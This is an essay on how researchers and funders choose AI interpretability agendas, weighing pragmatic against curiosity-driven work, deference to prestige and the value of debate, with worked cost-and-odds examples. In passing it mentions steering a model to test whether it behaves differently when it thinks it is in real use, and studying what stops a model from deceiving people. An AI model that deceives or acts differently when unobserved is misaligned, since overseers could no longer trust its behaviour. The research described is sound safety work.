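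Lindsey is wary of relying on objective tasks before the final check. His group's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Google DeepMind's team admires this approach but doubts that most people can copy it, because Lindsey's group has excellent judgment and early access to new models that hardly anyone has examined. Both reasons are plausible, but we can't tell from one successful group of five people how much of its success came from looser rules. Google DeepMind's team has also published no comparison showing how well its own rules work.

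The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a more fundamental criticism. It argues that judging research by how much it improves a chosen measurement tends to displace judging it by what it teaches people about a model. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, then have to compete with people who don't. Projects survive if they beat those competitors, whether or not they taught anyone much. The essay cites Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, whose explanations researchers can't trace to particular parts of an activation.

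The team's partial answer is that a task can test understanding directly. For example, researchers might predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving people, and then try it. In such projects, the team cares more about whether the prediction was surprising and correct than about beating every other method. The essay therefore goes too far in advising researchers to commit to either understanding or measurement, but its worry about which projects survive seems right, particularly when the people deciding can see a benchmark score at a glance and would need a day to judge an explanation.

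### Curiosity and its risks

Segerie and Ngo would give a newcomer nearly opposite advice. Segerie thinks the only way to judge an agenda is to argue about its content. He thinks it is too easy to say that an agenda will help without asking how, and he wanted Google DeepMind and OpenAI to publish plans of what they expected their interpretability work to achieve. Ngo thinks that choosing this way draws people away from important science, partly because considering only plans that would work within ten years creates a "sense of scarcity and tension".

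David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, also replied to Google DeepMind's team with the essay *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). He compared pragmatic interpretability to the Venetian trade in spectacles, which was extremely useful but would not have revealed the moons of Jupiter. He wrote that Galileo had no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky and was just curious. A reader objected that Galileo had been struggling with deep questions about the universe for years and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited the essay to say more about Copernicus.

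The correction makes Bau's advice more useful. Even if a curious researcher can't predict what her discovery will be good for, she can state the question she is trying to answer and what observation would surprise her. Someone else can judge her project from these, which is much of what Segerie wants.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose work on digital money influenced Bitcoin, mostly follows his own curiosity but would hesitate to encourage others to do the same, even safety researchers. He thinks curiosity also produced the AI systems that people now worry about, and that some dangers are hard to recognise, so work that ignores them could make things worse. He suspects that some of his own interests, including early cryptocurrency, may have done more harm than good. In his view, choosing well in a fast-changing world takes a lot of explicit reasoning about consequences.

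Dai also said that people are very bad at such reasoning, and Ngo argued that they should therefore prefer strategies that require less of it. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants every researcher to work out the long-term effects of her work, but it doesn't answer Dai's point that curiosity can lead to harm. A researcher who can't predict her project's long-term effects can still take a narrower precaution and ask, before publishing, whether her result would help developers build more capable models sooner than it would help anyone make them safer.

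### Deference and prestige

Dan Hendrycks blames the popularity of mechanistic interpretability partly on a culture of "genius worship", particularly of Chris Olah. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that he also blames the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of the grantmakers associated with them. Transformer describes a field in which a small circle of donors pays for much of the training and research, and researchers and funders often share offices and friends. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, one of those donors.

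People can also join a field for reasons unrelated to admiration. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models at universities, wrote in 2024, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." If one agenda has the most supervisors and grants, a student can sensibly choose it without believing it is the best, but other people may then take her choice as a sign that it is.

Suppose an agenda has even odds of being good, and each expert judges agendas correctly 60% of the time. If three experts independently recommend it, the odds that it is good rise to 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1. If the second and third are only repeating the first, the odds are 1.5 to 1. A newcomer who hears the same opinion from 20 people should therefore find out how many of them formed it independently.

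Hendrycks is right that deference to famous researchers is a danger, but it is unclear how much of the field's growth it explains. Many people joined because results impressed them, and one reader replied that a few people really do have far more influence than most, which makes it reasonable to pay them special attention. A student who gives up ambitious interpretability because Nanda did is deferring just as much as one who took it up because of Olah. Students have better reason to defer on whether an experiment was sound, which experts can check, than on which agenda will succeed, because there is little evidence that eminence helps in predicting that.

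### What the debates are good for

Arguments between researchers often reveal assumptions that neither side had stated. Rohin Shah assumed from Ngo's doubts about incremental safety work that Ngo thought AI would probably end in disaster, and was surprised to learn that Ngo put the chance below 50%. Ngo then admitted that he had exaggerated when he wrote that everyone seemed to have given up. They didn't reach agreement, but the exchange showed that they disagreed about whether modest improvements add up, which matters more to a researcher's choice of agenda than either man's overall pessimism.

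Debates can also correct claims about the past. Potts disputes the claim that interpretability hasn't contributed to better AI, citing cases such as a 2013 method for visualising image classifiers, which its inventors used to design a better classifier. Debates can draw attention to neglected work too. Bau thinks the most important use of interpretability is to teach people things that AI systems have learned, and that the field does too little of it. A student who had read only about lie detectors might never have considered that use.

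Debates over agendas are a poor way to settle how likely an agenda is to succeed. In a debate called *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the sceptic thought current work was very far from useful but granted that "it's hard to be very confident that a new field won't work". Both claims are consistent with giving the field a 5% chance of success or a 40% chance.

Even correct arguments may not change anyone's mind until there are results. Google DeepMind's team thanks Shah for being right about many of its current views well before its members were. They had discussed these questions with him for years, yet they say they would have struggled to reach their conclusion about autoencoders without testing them on proxy tasks. The most useful thing a researcher can take from a debate is therefore often an experiment that would make one side look wrong.

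### Three researchers with different choices

A student with no commitments may have programmed a little and read the arguments on both sides. Her estimate of whether anyone will fully understand a large model should have almost no effect on her choice of first project, because most of what she learns will be useful in other agendas. Good supervision matters more, and it is scarce. According to the publication Transformer, applications to MATS, a leading training programme for AI safety, rose about twentyfold in three years.

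The team's advice suits her well. The team recommends that people early in their careers start with a tentative task, explore for a few days and then revise it, because following curiosity alone requires judgment they haven't yet developed. If each two-week project had a 25% chance of leading to something worth continuing, six of them would give her an 82% chance of finding at least one. She would also discover which kind of work she is good at, which she can't learn from debates over agendas. She should change the plan if a good supervisor offers her a slower project, since learning to finish something difficult is valuable too.

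Toy models are tiny networks that researchers train to do simple tasks. Google DeepMind's team holds work on them to a higher standard because it may reveal only quirks of tiny networks. Suppose a specialist with five years' experience on toy models could produce ten good results a year on them or six on large models, while a typical researcher could produce two or four. She would be five times as productive as the typical researcher on toy models but only one and a half times as productive on large ones. If the field needs both kinds of result, she should keep working on toy models.

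That conclusion depends on how much toy-model results are worth. If each is worth less than 60% as much as a result on a large model, her six results on large models are worth more than her ten on small ones, and she should switch. She could take two weeks to test this by using one of her toy-model findings to predict how a large public model will fail, then checking the prediction. Several failed predictions would be a good reason to move, though one wouldn't show that her five years were wasted. If she stays, superposition would be a sensible topic, since the team itself considers it one of the few that have remained relevant across several kinds of network.

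A funder has more options than either of them, because she can pay for a first test before committing to a project. If ten projects would cost $500,000 each and she expects one to succeed, funding them all would cost $5 million. Instead, she could spend $50,000 on an early test of each and pay the remaining $450,000 only to those that pass.

| | Fund everything | Test passes 80% of good projects | Test passes 35% of good projects |
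|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $5.0 million | $2.1 million | $1.9 million |
| Expected successes | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Successes per $1 million | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

In both versions of the test, 30% of the bad projects pass. With a good test, the funder gets nearly twice as many successes for her money. But slow projects might have few results that early, and if only 35% of the good projects pass, she would do slightly better without a test. She could let applicants with slow projects propose their own first milestone and ask someone outside the field's usual circle to judge whether reaching it would mean anything.
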